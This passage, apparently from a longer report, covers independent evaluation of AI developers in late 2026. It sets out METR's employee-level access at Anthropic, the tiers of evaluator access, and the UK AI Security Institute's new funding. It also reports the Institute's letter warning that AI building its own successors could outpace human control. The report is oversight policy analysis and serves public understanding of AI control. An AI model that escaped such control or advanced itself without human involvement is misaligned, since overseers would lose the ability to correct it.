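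In September 2026 Anthropic promised outsiders closer access than AISI is known to have had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He gave METR as an example of a suitable organisation.

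The arrangement is not known to include AISI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR had begun work. The company was also using SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organisations but named only Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also listed Faculty, a British AI company. None of these is a public authority, though AISI could be among the organisations that Anthropic did not name.

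Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who have no shares in the company. AISI seems to meet both criteria, and Anthropic has not publicly explained AISI's absence. One possible reason is the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI, because a British team inside Anthropic could have seen those models months before release.

Anthropic has given METR generous terms. CNA reported that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish their conclusions without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the decision,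 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

UA.News reported that METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish freely. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about the value of METR's role. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it but said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners. thezvi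 argued that developers had not provided fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

European officials may still benefit from METR's work, because the Code requires Anthropic to include any available reports from outside evaluators when it sends the AI Office a Model Report. AISI has no similar right, but it can read whatever METR publishes.

### Britain's position at the end of 2026

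In the autumn of 2026 British ministers gave AISI more money and a more prominent role, but no new powers. The Straits Times reported that an extra £120 million for the institute, announced on 24 October, came with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The extra funding for AISI can pay for more specialists and safer test environments, but it cannot guarantee that a developer will hand over its next model.

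On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations. They saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that nobody knew how to fully ensure that AI models always act as their developers intend (HeadTopics, *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*).

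The directors were particularly concerned about companies using AI to build their next models. They thought this had brought recursive self-improvement without human involvement much closer in recent months. They concluded that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they said they were "highly uncertain".

The letter was about the whole industry, not Claude in particular. AISI's claim about present safeguards is well supported, since AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its forecast is harder to check. The lack of evidence that today's methods will work on future systems does not prove that they will fail, but it is a reason for developers to produce that evidence before building those systems.

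Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that he had pressed both men on what their own research showed, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. It did not report their answers or any promise by Amodei.

Two days later Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister. His office announced that he had asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible and was offering AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for the public good. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's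 next meeting, in Miami.

The announcement included a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and their IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not include a power for AISI to demand a model, so Burnham was relying on developers' consent, as Rishi Sunak had in 2023. Neither the government nor Anthropic is known to have said whether AISI will test the postponed model before its release.
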